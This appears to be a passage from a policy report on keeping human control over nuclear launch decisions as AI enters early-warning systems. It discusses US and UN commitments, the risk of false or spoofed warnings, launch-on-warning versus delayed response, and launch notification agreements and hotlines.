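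| US defence authorisation act, fiscal 2025 | The execution of the president's decisions | Statement of policy in US law |
| UN General Assembly resolution, 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems | Non-binding; no nuclear-armed state voted for it |
| US report to the nuclear treaty review conference, 2026 | Informing and executing the president's decisions | National commitment |

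The American law protects the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President". It would stop software from launching missiles on its own, but that passage does not cover software that leads a president to launch them. The 2026 American report is broader because "informing" a decision plausibly includes warning. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) reports that Russia told the same conference that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces.

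The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) comes closest to addressing the deception of warning systems. It demands human control and oversight of the whole command system, and mentions intrusion and misleading AI output as possible causes of nuclear use. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this control into practice.

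The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The committee vote the previous month was 115 to 8. The United Nations lists Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as voting against. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

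The votes do not mean that these governments want machines to launch nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had promised human control in a joint paper in 2022. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the American delegation said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI because it risked "creating a global governance regime". That is an objection to international oversight, and Washington may have opposed the nuclear resolution for the same reason, though this is an inference.

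The principle still has wide support. India told a UN committee in October 2026 that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges*. ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026) reported that 75 states called for full human control at a December conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

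### When the human sees a false picture

Human control prevents a computer from launching weapons on its own, but it gives much less protection when the person sees only what the computer reports. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, makes this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025). He worries that AI will give leaders false confidence in their information, and that they may not know AI has shaped it.

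Human review of a warning adds protection only if the reviewer has enough time and independent information, as Petrov did and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not. Checking the warning on a second screen does not help if both screens take their data from the same fusion software. Even if people caught nine in ten of a system's accidental errors because those errors looked strange, a deceiver would try to imitate the kind they miss.

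Time pressure can turn human approval into a formality. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, cites a report that the Pentagon's Project Maven lets an operator approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, the time for each target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds. Ford, a former senior State Department official for arms control, says he cannot judge whether this makes the decisions worse. He thinks well-designed AI could help a president, who would now have only a few minutes and a limited set of prepared options. AI could explain the consequences of each option more clearly, but this would not correct a false warning.

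Shanahan recommends that intelligence assessments supporting nuclear options disclose any use of generative AI. With such a disclosure, the commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship would have known that a chatbot had contributed to the report. He also wants armed forces to trace how AI in ordinary military systems could influence nuclear decisions. That would be a large task, since the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command and communications systems, and many other systems feed data into them.

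Kimball proposes a physical "firebreak" between AI used for early warning and the authority to launch. This would stop a false detection from triggering weapons directly, but it would not prevent a president from believing the warning and ordering a launch. It would also slow the response somewhat, and a government that wanted automated retaliation would object to it. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026), he calls human control necessary but insufficient, and notes that governments have no agreed definition of it and no way to enforce it.

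### Waiting, and the deterrence case against it

Moving away from launch on warning would protect against every kind of false warning, because the absence of explosions would eventually show that the warning was false. Crews would not need to know whether a spoofer, an intruder or a broken chip had caused it. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. India has long supported de-alerting, or taking weapons off high readiness so that nobody can fire them within minutes.

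The United States adopted launch under attack in 1979 because it feared that a Soviet first strike would destroy its land-based missiles and command centres. Falcone and colleagues argue that this reason has weakened. They cite simulations by MIT researchers in which hundreds of American missiles survived in their silos. A Russian first strike would also leave the United States fewer military targets to hit, since many Russian silos would be empty.

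The case for keeping the option of immediate launch is that it makes an attack less likely to appear worthwhile. If a country promises to wait, an enemy may hope to destroy enough missiles, leaders and communications to weaken or prevent the response. Having missiles that can survive an attack only partly addresses this problem, because somebody must also survive to give the order and have a way to send it. A country would have to protect its leadership and communications, probably at great expense, before it could wait with confidence.

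Ford writes more generally that nuclear deterrence works by creating some risk of escalation, so removing all risk would leave almost no deterrence. That does not mean every risk deters. An opponent can avoid retaliation for an attack by not attacking, but it cannot stop a third party or a faulty satellite from causing a false warning. The danger of an accidental launch may make governments more cautious in a crisis, but it also threatens those that have shown restraint.

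The deterrence objection is stronger for countries whose weapons are easier to destroy. Chinese strategists value a rapid response for this reason, and Russia appears to have less warning time than the United States. The United States has the strongest grounds for waiting because its missile submarines at sea can survive a strike on its silos. De-alerting would also create a new danger, because countries restoring their weapons to readiness in a crisis might mistake each other's precautions for preparations to attack.

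A participant at the Federation of American Scientists' February 2026 meeting argued that delay can reduce escalation by allowing time for diplomacy. If AI saves crews two minutes, commanders could use that time to check a warning instead of demanding an earlier report. This would weaken deterrence only slightly, but someone would have to make it a rule before the technology arrives.

### Launch notices, shared data and hotlines

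New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. Several older arrangements for preventing a mistaken alarm do not depend on it.

| Arrangement | Which failure it addresses | Position after New START |
|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet launch notification agreement, 1988 | Mistaking a missile test for an attack | Separate agreement that New START's expiry did not end |
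| Hague Code of Conduct | Mistaking a missile test or space launch for an attack | Voluntary; 140 participants, including Russia but not China |
| US–Russian hotline and risk reduction centres | Misreading the other side's actions | Older than New START and legally separate from it |
| Joint US–Russian warning centre | An error in one country's sensors | Planned in 2000 but never opened |
| US–Chinese military crisis communications | Misreading the other side's actions | Agreement in September 2026 to sign a memorandum |

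A legal commitment does not guarantee that every notice arrives. When Russia suspended New START in 2023, it said it would continue to send launch notices under the 1988 agreement. Belkin (2026), in *США призвали КНР уведомлять о запуске баллистических ракет*, reported that the US State Department urged China in July 2026 to make notification commitments like those of the other four recognised nuclear powers. This suggests that Washington still regarded Russia's commitments as current, though it does not show how well Russia or the United States was keeping them.

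In August, the United States and 40 other countries asked for at least 24 hours' notice of ballistic missile and space launches. They wanted notices to include the class of missile, the time and place of launch and the planned trajectory, according to Gokce (2026) in *41 nations urge 24-hour advance notice for ballistic missile, space launches*. China had just launched a missile from a submarine into the Pacific after giving Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Papua New Guinea several hours' notice, according to Eurasia Review's *More Than 40 Countries Urge 24-Hour Notice Before Ballistic Missile Tests*.

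Chinese officials rejected the request as politically motivated and pointed out that China does not belong to the Hague Code, according to Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026). Kommersant's *Запускаю без предупреждения* (2026) adds that experts linked the American position to a wish for intelligence on Chinese missiles. Advance notice does help with collecting such intelligence, since a day is enough for other countries to move ships, aircraft and sensors into position to watch the test.

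The Norwegian rocket launch of 1995 showed that a launch notice does not help if it never reaches the radar crews. A reliable notification system would let crews identify many harmless launches, but it could make a spoofed missile look more serious, because an unannounced track would have fewer innocent explanations if every country announced its tests. An attacker could also try to disguise a real strike as an announced test, so crews would still have to compare the track with the details in the notice.

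Shared warning data would offer a more direct check on a planted track, because a deceiver would have to fool another country's sensors too. The United States and Russia tried this briefly around New Year 2000, when officers from both countries watched American warning data together in Colorado in case the date change caused computer failures. Later that year they agreed to build a permanent centre in Moscow, but it never opened. Sharing can reveal what a country's sensors are able to detect, and the recipient may distrust the data in a crisis. Sharing should work best against deception by a third party, since neither country would then gain by misleading the other.

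The newest arrangements come from the September 2026 summit between the United States and China. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that President Trump and President Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on communication between their armed forces in a crisis. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* described the Chinese statement as light on details. Trump said he did not want to open American AI work to China, which may limit how much either side explains about an incident.

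An accused government could use a hotline to deny that it had launched anything, but an attacker would deny it too. To be convincing, the accused government would have to offer evidence the other side could check, such as sensor data or the location of the submarine that had supposedly fired. It might refuse to reveal a submarine's position even to prevent a war. Checking the evidence would also take time, and a president planning to launch before the warheads land would have only a few minutes for the call.
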